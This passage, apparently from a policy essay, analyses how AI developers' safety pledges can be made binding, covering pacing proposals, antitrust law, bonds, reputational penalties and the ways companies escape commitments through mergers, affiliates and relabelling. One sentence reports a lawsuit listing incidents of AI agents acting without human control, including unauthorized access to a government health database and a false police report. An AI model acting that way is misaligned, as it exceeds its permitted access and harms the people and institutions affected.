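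Two months later Amodei turned the second step into an outline for legislation. It would require developers to assess risks and accept outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also bar them from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own first steps, a 14-day version of that wait and a six-week delay to one training run, bind only Anthropic, which can end either one on its own.

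Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effects of these measures with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The median estimates, which are very uncertain, are that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress by about two weeks. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue in the meantime.

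If these estimates are roughly right, the rule about how developers use new models matters more than the delay that made the news. Even the longer wait is short by Lifland's standards, because he thinks making superintelligent AI safe would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs and whether China would agree to slow down.

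### The antitrust problem

Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to train larger models for six months, their customers would wait longer for better products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bars competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Courts usually condemn an agreement that does nothing but limit output without asking whether it was reasonable. Companies can be fined $100 million or more, executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

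Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust claim. An engineers' society forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

This strictness is also practical, because competitors who may lawfully agree to slow down for the public's benefit can use such agreements to serve themselves instead. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay installing them. The companies settled without admitting that they had done so.

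Developers that want to coordinate still have several routes.

1. **Agree on safety standards instead of speed.** Courts weigh the benefits of a shared testing method against any harm to competition. A company that fails the test might then delay its model, but it would decide that for itself. The Accord's controls fit this route.
2. **Ask first.** The Justice Department can issue a letter saying whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter does not stop states or customers from suing.
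3. **Ask for a law.** Competitors may lobby together, even for a rule that would restrict all of them. If Congress enacted Amodei's waiting period, the companies would only be obeying it.
4. **Use the Defense Production Act.** Under section 708, the government can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies for national defense, which gives them a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive agreement would do. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

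Government involvement does not by itself protect the Accord's signatories from antitrust suits. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, helps lead the new task force. That makes a federal case against the signatories less likely, but a later administration or a customer could still sue. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not escape the Sherman Act by showing that officials had known about their scheme and gone along with it.

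A company can lawfully slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, but inviting competitors to join may violate antitrust law. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors that the company would stop undercutting its only major rival if the rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, even without showing that the rival had accepted, and Valassis settled. "We will pause if Google pauses" is a similar offer, so a developer would be safer making it to Congress or a federal agency than to Google.

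### Waiting for everyone

A company risks little by promising to hold back if all its rivals do, when they are unlikely to agree. In the first section's example, a pause would lose the company 30 units. If it sees a one-in-fifty chance that all its rivals will join, the expected loss from promising is only 0.6 units, and it can receive praise for the promise immediately. Since February 2026, Anthropic has listed its strictest security standard as a recommendation for the whole industry, which places no obligation on the company until others adopt it.

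The usual reply is that restraint by one company may only put another ahead. In the second table, a developer that restrains alone gets 0 and its rival gets 15. The public may be no safer either, if the less careful company then leads. This is a good argument against a long pause by a single company, but a weaker one against small steps, because rivals can copy them and sometimes do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Sam Altman also promised outside evaluators employee-level access in the same month that Amodei did, although OpenAI has since delivered less.

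Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When new hires say they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but notes that candidates may name a practice mainly to please Anthropic. He also objects that Anthropic is itself racing to build superintelligence, and that its example encourages others to race.

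A pledge can also take effect before everyone has joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed only eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption to take effect. It also restricted members' trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave the others a reason to join. A pacing agreement could likewise take full effect once, say, four of the five leading developers had signed. Each could accept a 14-day wait on signing and a 60-day wait once the fourth signed, so that even the first to join would give up something.

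The pressure on outsiders is harder to copy. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train advanced models, has signed the Accord, and its refusal to supply developers that stayed out would be a powerful penalty. But an agreement between Nvidia and the developers to impose that penalty could be an illegal boycott. The government would have to impose a penalty instead, for example by buying AI services only from companies that had joined.

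## Bonds, hostages and reputation as stakes

A developer can post a *bond* without waiting for a government to threaten it with a penalty. It hands money or another asset to someone else in advance and agrees to forfeit the asset if it breaks a promise. Unlike a covenant's penalty, a bond can be collected without proving a loss, because someone else already holds it.

### How large the stake has to be

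A stake deters a company only if the chance of losing it, multiplied by its size, is greater than the gain from breaking the promise. The company loses the stake only if someone detects the breach and whoever holds the stake then enforces the forfeit. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, the company has only a one-in-four chance of losing the stake.

Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn an extra $20 billion a year, but the developer's safety framework requires six more months of work before release. Skipping that work would be worth about $10 billion. If doing so carried a one-in-four chance of forfeiting the stake, the stake would have to exceed $40 billion to deter the developer.

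| Stake | Amount | Expected loss at one in four |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty per violation under California's SB 53 | $1 million | $250,000 |
| A large cash deposit | $100 million | $25 million |
| Maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, on turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $375 million |
| Facebook's privacy penalty of 2019 | $5 billion | $1.25 billion |
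| The bond needed in this case | Over $40 billion | Over $10 billion |

A smaller bond, a little over $10 billion, would be enough to stop the company from weakening its policy openly. Everyone can see a published change, so if forfeiture is automatic, the company would almost certainly lose the bond. But if the company could earn 12 percent a year by investing the money in its business and the deposit pays 4 percent, even a $10 billion bond would cost it $800 million a year in lost returns.

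### Hostages

The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the old practice of exchanging hostages in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his victim but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim can promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. If the victim confesses to a crime of his own, however, he gives the kidnapper a way to punish him for talking, and the kidnapper can safely let him go.

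In *Credible Commitments* (1983), Williamson applied the idea to business. A supplier may hesitate to build a factory that only one customer can use, but if the customer pays for part of it, the customer also loses money by walking away. Williamson also suggested that a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the uglier one as a hostage, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. A good hostage is worth a lot to whoever gives it and little to whoever holds it. If a safety group could both rule that a developer had broken its promise and keep the $40 billion, it would have a strong incentive to find a breach.

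The holder must also be willing to take the stake if the company breaks its promise. Doing so may not benefit the holder by then, and a company that expects leniency will not be deterred.

*Commitments by Hostage Posting*, a survey of this research, adds that a hostage can also compensate the injured side and serve as a signal. On a $10 billion bond, a developer that sees a 5 percent chance of breaking its promise expects to lose $500 million, while one that sees a 50 percent chance expects to lose $5 billion. Outsiders could therefore learn something from a refusal to post the bond, although an honest developer might also refuse because it distrusts the judge.

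### Reputation as future profit

Most companies have never posted a bond, but they still have a reputation to lose. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that is enough to keep a company honest without court enforcement. They assumed that every customer learns of cheating at once and never trusts the company again. Even then, a company will cheat if competition has pushed its prices down to its costs, because it has no future profit to lose. To keep it honest, customers have to pay somewhat more than the product costs to make, so that the company would lose that extra profit by cheating.

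In their model, a company keeps its word as long as the one-time profit from cheating is less than (1 + *r*)/*r* times its ordinary profit per period, where *r* is the interest rate. At 5 percent, cheating has to bring in more than 21 times the ordinary profit to be worthwhile. But a developer that expects the next AI model to decide who wins the market will care much less about profits after that. If it discounts the future at 50 percent per period, the threshold falls to three times the ordinary profit.

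In Klein and Leffler's account, the customers who punish a company are also the people it cheated. A pause mostly protects people who have never bought anything from the developer, and companies seem to lose little reputation by harming such people. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, studied companies that broke pollution laws. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000, measured how each company's shares moved over the two days around the first press report, and compared the losses with the fines, which they knew in 148 cases. Any loss beyond the legal penalties would reflect damage to the company's reputation, but the companies lost about as much market value as the penalties alone would explain.

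Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis with newer data and again found no significant loss of reputation on average. The typical legal penalty had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the companies' market value, so legal penalties, the only stake that seemed to matter, had become less of a threat.

Companies that deceive their investors fare much worse than companies that pollute. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a 2008 paper by Karpoff, Lee and Martin, found that companies that misstated their accounts lost more than 7.5 times as much from damage to their reputations as from legal penalties. A company needs its investors' money, whereas the neighbors of a polluting factory may have no dealings with its owner.

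AI developers probably have more reputation at stake than the average polluter, because the press watches them closely and they compete for recruits who care about safety. A disaster traced to one company's model would surely hurt that company's reputation. But a company weakens a commitment before any disaster, when customers have lost nothing.

### Smokers and coal miners

In the best-known experiment with posted money, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered smokers a special savings account. Smokers who signed up deposited money over six months and could not withdraw it. The bank then tested their urine for nicotine. It returned the deposits, without interest, to those who passed and donated the other deposits to charity.

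The bond's main weakness was low uptake, as only 11 percent of the smokers who were offered it signed up. Of those who signed, 66 percent failed to quit. But the offer still raised the share of smokers who passed a surprise test at twelve months by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points, from a base of roughly 9 to 15 percent. If the offer affected only the people who signed, it produced at least three extra quitters for every eleven signers, which is a large effect.

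Signers chose their own stakes. The average deposit was only about $11, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and those who went on to fail deposited less than those who succeeded. Smokers could also cheat the scheduled six-month test, because a few weeks' warning let them pass by stopping for a few days. A developer that knows when an evaluator will visit has a similar opportunity.

A 1977 US law requires coal companies to post a bond, or financial guarantee, before they start mining, so that the regulator can restore the land if the company does not. *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, counted about $10.2 billion of these bonds. Outside companies backed about three-quarters of the total in return for a fee. Cash and other collateral made up 12 percent, and the remaining 12 percent were *self-bonds*, in which a financially healthy mining company simply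 promises to pay.

Mine operators forfeited more than 450 guarantees between July 2007 and June 2016. The money covered the cost of restoring the land in about 52 percent of cases and fell short in about 22 percent. In the rest, regulators did not yet know whether it would be enough. Some guarantees fell short because the operator had departed from its mining plan, and others because mining had caused water pollution nobody had budgeted for.

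Self-bonds failed when regulators needed them. Three of the largest coal companies held about $2 billion of self-bonds in total when they went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. AP's *Wyoming, Arch Coal reach bankruptcy bonding deal* reported that Arch Coal owed Wyoming $486 million in guarantees and that the state agreed to accept up to $75 million during the bankruptcy. Wyoming Public Media (2016) reported that Arch had told the court that posting proper security would take more than 80 percent of its available funds.

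Wyoming also ordered another operator to replace a self-bond of $411 million. The company went bankrupt without doing so. The state was unwilling to stop it from mining without a valid guarantee, reasoning that a working mine was more likely to pay for its own cleanup. The operator replaced the bond about 17 months after the order. By late 2017 all three bankrupt companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, so taxpayers mostly avoided paying for the cleanup.

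A developer that promises to pay $10 billion if it breaks its pledge is offering a self-bond. If it breaks the pledge because it is running out of money, it will not be able to pay.

An outside guarantor can improve safety as well as provide the money. Since 2001, Texas has in effect required oil and gas drillers to buy insurance for damage they could not pay for themselves. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers set the price according to a driller's finances and safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small drillers' environmental records improved substantially and that production moved to larger companies with better records. Large drillers, which could already pay for their own spills, did not noticeably change.

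A leading AI developer, like a large driller, could pay for the damage from an ordinary accident. But a catastrophe could do more damage than the whole company is worth, which would put it in the position of a small driller. A guarantor would struggle to price the risk of catastrophe. It could more easily judge whether the company was likely to keep a specific promise, and would have a reason to inspect the company's testing before backing the company.

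### What developers have lost by weakening promises

Wildeford's 2025 essay *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* concluded that companies can withdraw from such commitments whenever they want and face "minimal immediate repercussions". In 2018, after employees protested against its work for the Pentagon, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Its parent company's shares fell about 7 percent the next day, but investors mostly blamed the slow growth in cloud computing and the plan to invest $75 billion that year, both of which the company had just reported.

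Anthropic's shares were not yet trading when it dropped its pause pledge, so there was no market price to show the reaction. It lost trust among people who follow AI safety, but there is no public sign that many customers left. The largest loss of business linked to one of its safety commitments came instead from keeping its limits on military use. Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that its safety stance might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

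Critics expect Anthropic's stock market listing to make its safety promises harder to keep. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026) and *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) both describe shareholder pressure as a test of the company's commitments. Its shares rose when it announced a six-week delay, which is a small piece of evidence against the critics' view, but investors have not yet had to react to a weakened commitment.

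Employees can do more damage by leaving than customers can, because a developer cannot easily replace its best researchers. In autumn 2026, some safety-minded employees resigned publicly from Anthropic and OpenAI. They objected to how the companies were handling AI risk in general, and they left months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, so their resignations are hard to count as a penalty for dropping it.

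Resignations can also make the next weakening easier. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 safety researchers quit when it drops a promise. The company loses their skills, but it also loses the people most likely to object next time. Staff have more influence if many of them threaten to leave before the decision. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, but to bring back a chief executive rather than to defend a safety rule.

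### Claims by investors and accident victims

Investors can sue a company that misled them about something important if they lost money when the truth came out. Karpoff's work suggests that deceiving investors does a company the most damage, so a company might make a safety promise more secure by repeating it to investors.

General promises are unlikely to support such a claim. Hewlett-Packard promoted its ethics code while its chief executive was violating it, but in 2017 a federal appeals court rejected the investors' suit because such codes are aspirational. Specific statements about safety are riskier for a company. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million and its former chief executive paid $1 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had misled investors about the 737 MAX after the crashes.

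According to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, Anthropic's filing contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". These warnings do not fully protect the company from investor lawsuits, because the legal protection that Congress gave to companies' forecasts does not cover initial public offerings. But investors can recover only their own losses, so they have nothing to sue over if a company weakens its safety policy and its shares go up.

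Accident victims could also use a published promise in a negligence suit, where they have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts often look at what similar companies do. Wildeford, drawing on a paper by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, explains that a voluntary practice can therefore become a legal standard once it is common in the industry. A promise that the developer has since dropped could also count against it in court, because it suggests that the company once considered the precaution necessary and feasible.

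If every developer drops the same precaution, a court can still find all of them careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

Negligence law still leaves a large gap in deterrence, because it applies only after someone is hurt and because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose releasing a model six months early adds a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would wipe out a company worth $500 billion. The expected loss to its owners is $5 billion, half of the $10 billion they gain by releasing early in the example above.

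Some plaintiffs are suing before a disaster happens. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated November, is a suit by Public Citizen and three other groups against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. It lists incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including unauthorized access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the groups win, the companies will have to change how they operate, but because the groups are asking for a court order rather than damages, the suit puts little of the companies' money at risk.

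### Designing a bond for an AI developer

A developer short of cash could pledge its own shares. An outside agent would hold them in escrow and transfer them to someone else if the company broke its promise. If a promised pause would reduce the company's value from $500 billion to $450 billion, a pledge of 10 percent of the company's shares would cancel out the gain from skipping the pause, as long as forfeiture was certain. If the chance of forfeiture were 50 percent, the company would have to pledge 20 percent.

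The value of this bond of escrowed shares grows with the company, so nobody has to keep adding to it. But it has some of the weakness of a self-bond. If a pause would leave the company worth only $100 billion, the owners would have to put more than 80 percent of the company at risk. Investors are unlikely to agree to that, so escrowed shares suit promises that are expensive to keep but don't threaten the company's survival.

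It also matters who receives the forfeited shares. If the agent canceled the founders' shares, the other stockholders would own more of the company and profit from the breach. A charity with no part in the ruling is a better recipient, though perhaps not for every founder. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, so losing shares to a cause they support might not trouble them much.

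For Anthropic's co-founders, control may be a better hostage than money. Their Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the company's general vote but no claim on profits. The charter could transfer that share to the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the company weakened a protected duty without the Trust's consent. The founders would then lose something they evidently value, without making any other investor poorer. But because the Trust would gain power from a breach, someone else would have to decide whether one had happened.

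A bond that only the company can lose may not worry the people who run it. The court that approved Peabody Energy's deal to cover part of $1.14 billion in cleanup liabilities during its bankruptcy also approved a bonus plan for the company's six top executives, ABI noted. An AI developer could instead put some of its executives' shares at risk.

Suppose an executive owns $5 billion of stock, and breaking a safety commitment would raise its value by 10 percent, or $500 million. If breaking it carried a 50 percent chance of forfeiture, the executive would have to stake about 18 percent of the holding for the expected loss to match the gain. Staking a year's salary instead would make no difference. The company would also have to promise not to replace the forfeited shares with new ones. Executives with this much at stake would have an added reason to hide bad test results, so someone else should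 control the tests.

A bond also needs a judge whom the company cannot dismiss and who gains nothing from either outcome. The judge's task will be easier if forfeiture depends on a plain fact, such as whether an evaluator signed a certificate before release. Banks already offer a suitable instrument, the *standby letter of credit*. The bank pays when it receives a specified document, without investigating the dispute behind it. It then recovers the money from its customer, so it will want security in advance.

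Wyoming's experience suggests that a judge may hesitate to order a forfeit large enough to ruin the company. Once a company has lost its whole bond, the bond gives it no further reason to keep its promise. Monthly forfeits would reduce both problems. In the first section's example, the company loses 2.5 units a month during a pause. If it forfeited 3 units for every month the weaker policy stayed in force, it would save money by restoring the pledge at any point while some of the bond remained.

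Few developers would volunteer for a bond of this size, just as most of the smokers did not volunteer for one of $11. A company could start with a promise that is cheap to keep and easy to check, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on later ones. If skipping the wait were worth $400 million and an embedded evaluator had an 80 percent chance of catching it, a bond of just over $500 million would be enough to deter the company. For a long pause, the coal law is a more realistic model because it requires the guarantee before work can start.

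## Ways around an entrenched commitment

A bond pays out only if the company breaks its promise as written, and a company can often avoid a promise's effect without changing its wording. It can eliminate its charter through a merger, reincorporate in another state, move risky work to an affiliate, redefine a key word or narrow what the promise covers. It can also replace the people who apply the promise, or not apply it at all. A clause that only makes the text hard to amend prevents none of this.

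### Mergers and reincorporation

Suppose a Delaware company's charter requires 80 percent of the votes to change its safety clause, and stockholders with 55 percent want to remove it. The company creates an empty subsidiary whose charter is identical except that it lacks the clause. It then merges into the subsidiary, which takes over its name, staff and models. Delaware normally requires only a majority of the voting shares for a merger, so 55 percent is enough unless the charter sets a higher threshold for mergers.

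The outcome of two Delaware cases depended on whether a charter did provide otherwise. When Warner Communications merged with Time in 1989, one class of Warner's preferred stockholders had a right to vote on charter changes that harmed them. The merger swapped their shares for Time shares, and both sides accepted that this left them worse off. But the Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Warner Commun. v. Chris-craft Indus* (1989) that they had no vote, because the harm came from the swap and not from any change to the charter.

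In April 1998 Avatex created a subsidiary, Xetava, and the next day announced plans to merge into it. Xetava would then rename itself Avatex. The preferred stockholders, who argued that their shares held all the company's value, would get about 73 percent of the common stock and lose their special protections. One class had a right to vote on any harmful amendment or repeal of the charter, "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", a phrase that Warner's charter lacked. In *Elliott Associates, LP v. Avatex Corp* (1998), the Delaware Supreme Court held that those words gave the class a vote, with a two-thirds majority needed to approve the merger. Another class of Avatex preferred stock lacked the phrase, so by the court's reasoning it had no vote.

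OpenAI's drafters knew about this problem. The California Attorney General's 2025 memorandum lists six kinds of action that the company can take only with its nonprofit parent's written approval. One is changing the charter or bylaws, "including by way of merger or otherwise", in a way that particularly harms the nonprofit's special shares. Another is amending Article III, which contains the mission and the safety term, but the memorandum does not mention mergers in that item. A lawyer could cite *Avatex* to argue that the company may therefore replace Article III through a merger without the nonprofit's approval.

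That argument might well fail, because the memorandum leaves the details to other documents, which may be broader, and because the nonprofit appoints the directors who would have to propose a merger. But California's right to 21 days' notice might not help, because the nonprofit owes that notice only before consenting to a change. If a merger did not need the nonprofit's consent, the nonprofit might not have to notify the state.

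Moving a company's incorporation to another state has also become easier. Since 2022, a Delaware company has needed approval from only a majority of its voting shares to convert into another state's corporation. Previously, every stockholder had to agree. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court applied its most lenient standard of review to TripAdvisor's plan to move to Nevada, because the company was not trying to escape an existing or threatened lawsuit. A safety duty that depends on Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations might be weaker in the new state. California's memorandum covers moving either headquarters but does not mention moving OpenAI's incorporation out of Delaware.

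### Moving the work to an affiliate

A promise usually binds the company that made it, and sometimes the companies it controls. The clothing retailer J.Crew showed how a borrower can move something valuable beyond a contract's reach. By 2016 it had pledged nearly everything it owned, including its brand, as security for loans of about $1.5 billion, and it had over $540 million of other debt coming due. King & Spalding's *How Did They Do It?* explains how it used three exceptions in the loan agreement:

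1. One exception let J.Crew invest up to $150 million in subsidiaries that had to follow the agreement's rules but did not guarantee the loan. Another let it invest $100 million in almost anything.
2. J.Crew combined the two to transfer most of its American trademarks, which it valued at exactly $250 million, to a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands.
3. The third exception let that subsidiary pass on whatever it had received in this way to an "unrestricted" subsidiary, which the loan agreement did not bind. J.Crew passed on the trademarks, and their new owner pledged them to other creditors.

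Some lenders sued, arguing among other things that the trademarks were worth far more than $250 million. A New York court refused to halt the plan, partly because a majority of the lenders had approved it. Locke Lord's *J. Crew Group, Inc* (2017) cites a press estimate that the original lenders would recover 41 cents on the dollar. Most of them settled for a partial repayment, a higher interest rate and tighter terms.

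A safety framework could contain exceptions that look harmless alone but together let a developer avoid its commitments. Suppose a framework lets a developer share unreleased models with research partners, and does not apply to products those partners sell. The developer could give a dangerous model to a partner it controls, and the partner could sell it to the public.

Lenders have since added clauses called J.Crew blockers, but many are narrow. CreditSights' *The Bottom Line* points out that a ban on moving intellectual property does little if the borrower's value is in its land or contracts. Wertman's *When half a defense is no defense at all* (2025) reports that 24 percent of deals in early 2025 restricted transfers of intellectual property and 23 percent restricted the creation of unrestricted subsidiaries, but only 12 percent did both.

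Buccola and Nini (2024), in *The Loan Market Response to Dropdown and Uptier Transactions*, read more than 600 loan contracts from 2016 to 2022 and found that about half allowed unrestricted subsidiaries, and that this share stayed constant after J.Crew. They conclude that the flexibility is often worth the risk to lenders. For example, a company might use such a subsidiary to give a fast-growing business its own financing. The lenders reacted quickly to a different trick in 2020, although critics had suggested that lenders who each hold a small piece of a loan are too scattered to demand better terms.

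A lender that leaves a gap in its contract may have decided that closing the gap would cost too much. But a gap in an AI developer's safety framework doesn't show whether the public would accept the risk, because the public had no part in negotiating the framework and will have none in negotiating the next one.

### Stretching an exception

Lenders were reacting to a maneuver by Serta Simmons, a mattress maker. Its 2016 loan agreement required lenders to share repayments in proportion to what they had lent, and the company needed the consent of every affected lender to change that rule. But the rule had exceptions, including one for "open market purchases" of the loans. In June 2020 Serta made a private deal with holders of 52.6 percent of its main loan. In what Serta called an open market purchase, they swapped $992 million of old loans for about $734 million of new debt that ranked ahead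 of everyone else's. They also lent Serta new money.

A bankruptcy judge agreed with Serta in 2023, but a federal appeals court reversed the decision on 31 December 2024. The appeals court held that an open market is one generally open to various buyers and sellers, which a private negotiation is not. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Fifth Circuit Pushes Back on Uptier Transactions in Serta* (2025) explains that the agreement also had an exception, with a detailed procedure, for auctions open to all lenders. That exception would have been redundant if any private deal counted as an open market purchase.

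The excluded lenders had themselves bought most of their loans expecting to make a similar deal that shut out the other group, according to Jones Day's *Fifth Circuit Rules that Serta Simmons Uptier Violated Credit Agreement* (2025).

In July 2026 the bankruptcy court ordered the lenders who had joined the deal to pay $261 million, or about $400 million with interest at 9 percent a year. These lenders had argued that a majority of lenders approved the deal by amending the agreement, but the judge replied that a majority could not give away a protection that belonged to every lender (Mayer Brown's *Serta Simmons Bedding* (2026)). Serta itself owed nothing, because its bankruptcy had wiped out the claims against it.

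This is encouraging for anyone who wants to entrench a safety promise, but the excluded lenders had to wait six years and suffered a measurable loss. The ruling also depended on the word "open". On the same day as the 2024 decision, a New York court upheld a similar deal by the telecommunications company Mitel, whose contract simply allowed it to "purchase" loans. Borrowers have learned from this. Khanna, in *Serta Decision Vindicates Minority Lenders and Market Consensus*, reports that 74 percent of American loan agreements in the first half of 2026 had a clause designed to block deals like Serta's, but 39 percent had an exception for privately negotiated purchases.

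### New labels and narrower coverage

AI developers can often avoid a duty by classifying a model as something the duty does not cover. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, explaining that the release was "experimental". The next month OpenAI said it would not publish a separate safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was not a "frontier" model. OpenAI's argument was reasonable, since it already had more capable models, but in both cases the company that owed the report also chose the label. Governments can do something similar by reinterpreting a constitution they cannot easily amend.

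A developer can also narrow the list of dangers a commitment covers. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would handle persuasion through other policies, such as its rules for users. It kept the framework's tests and safeguards for biological weapons and hacking, so a reader who checked only those sections would have missed the change.

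The most important gap in coverage may be that a promise applies only to public releases. A developer that is automating its own research could gain a great deal by using an unreleased model to design the next one.

### Replacing the people, or doing nothing

The strength of a right to approve changes depends on who holds it, and new directors can apply an unchanged text very differently. Unilever overrode the independent board of Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's most safety-minded directors left after they failed to remove Sam Altman. Fried, the law professor who has studied both cases, told Gioino that Altman selected the current board.

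Leaving a promise unfulfilled is even easier. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control superintelligent AI and promised it, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month after its two leaders resigned.

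OpenAI may have intended to keep the promise when it made it. Computing power was scarce, and product teams wanted it too. But nobody outside the company could demand the 20 percent, and OpenAI had not specified how much the team should receive each year, so it could have denied being in breach until the four years were almost over.

### How OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI changed

OpenAI has changed its structure more than once, with different effects on its promises.

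| Date | Change | Effect on earlier promises |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | OpenAI starts as a nonprofit | It promises to work for the public, free of pressure to make money |
| March 2019 | It creates a business under the nonprofit's control | Investors can now profit, but the first ones can earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the rest goes to the nonprofit |
| By 2023 | It changes the rule on profits | The cap will rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, *The Economist* reports |
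| October 2025 | The business becomes a public benefit corporation | The caps disappear, the nonprofit keeps control, and the charter gains a safety term |

Under the 2023 rule, the cap would have risen from 100 to about 207 times the investment in four years, and OpenAI could still have truthfully called its profits "capped".

OpenAI also promised in 2019 that only directors without a financial stake would vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. That rule covered decisions about payouts, but it could not prevent the company from needing investors' money later. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* describes reports that investors in two later funding rounds could demand back $26.6 billion, plus interest, if OpenAI did not end the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. These terms in effect set a financial penalty for keeping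 its earlier promise.

OpenAI clearly meant to get rid of the caps. Altman argued that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong developers. Obsolete replies that the caps would have mattered only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well, so investors had little reason to fight them unless they thought that was possible. OpenAI does not seem to have been trying to escape a particular safety duty. Its written safety terms ended up firmer than before because two attorneys general insisted on them, although it removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried told Gioino that he doubts the missing word matters much, given the states' conditions.

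DeepMind, a British AI company, tried to protect its promises by changing its legal structure. When Google bought it in 2014, the founders obtained terms against military use of their technology and a promise of an ethics board. *The Economist* reported in 2019 that a separate agreement would put any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built under that board's control. DeepMind's leaders thought no single company should control such powerful technology, so they spent years negotiating for a more independent legal status, including a structure used by nonprofits. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

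In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research group, and in 2025 it dropped its company-wide promise not to develop AI for weapons. There is no public evidence that Google rejected independence for DeepMind to weaken a safety rule. It had paid for DeepMind and wanted to use its research. DeepMind's founders had sold the company before securing the structure they wanted, so they had little left to bargain with.

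xAI's change was the least visible. Elon Musk founded it in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. By May 2024 it had given up this status, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public mission. CNBC reported the change from state records only in August 2025. xAI merged with Musk's social media company, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired the combined business in February 2026.

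xAI lost a legal duty to consider the public's interests, and it has not publicly explained why it gave up the status. The mergers look like ways to share money and computing power rather than attempts to evade a safety promise. They could still weaken one, because a framework that binds "xAI" leaves it unclear what happens if another part of SpaceX trains the next model.

### Drafting against avoidance

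A company could use any of the methods in this section to get around a simple promise such as "The company will not release a model above danger level 4 without the required safeguards." The following terms would block most of these methods, but they have drawbacks.

| Term | What it would say | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Successors | The duty binds anyone who takes over the company or its models, whether by merger, conversion, reincorporation or sale | Buyers will pay less, and lenders will find the models harder to sell if the company defaults |
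| Activities | Neither the company nor its affiliates may train, use, release or transfer a model above level 4 without the safeguards | Researchers need clearance even for safety tests on a dangerous model |
| Fixed definitions | "Level 4" keeps its original meaning unless an outside interpreter approves a looser one | The company may have to follow an outdated definition while it waits |
| Outside interpreter | A named panel decides what the terms mean and whether the company took a step mainly to avoid them | The company pays the panel and cannot be sure how it will rule |

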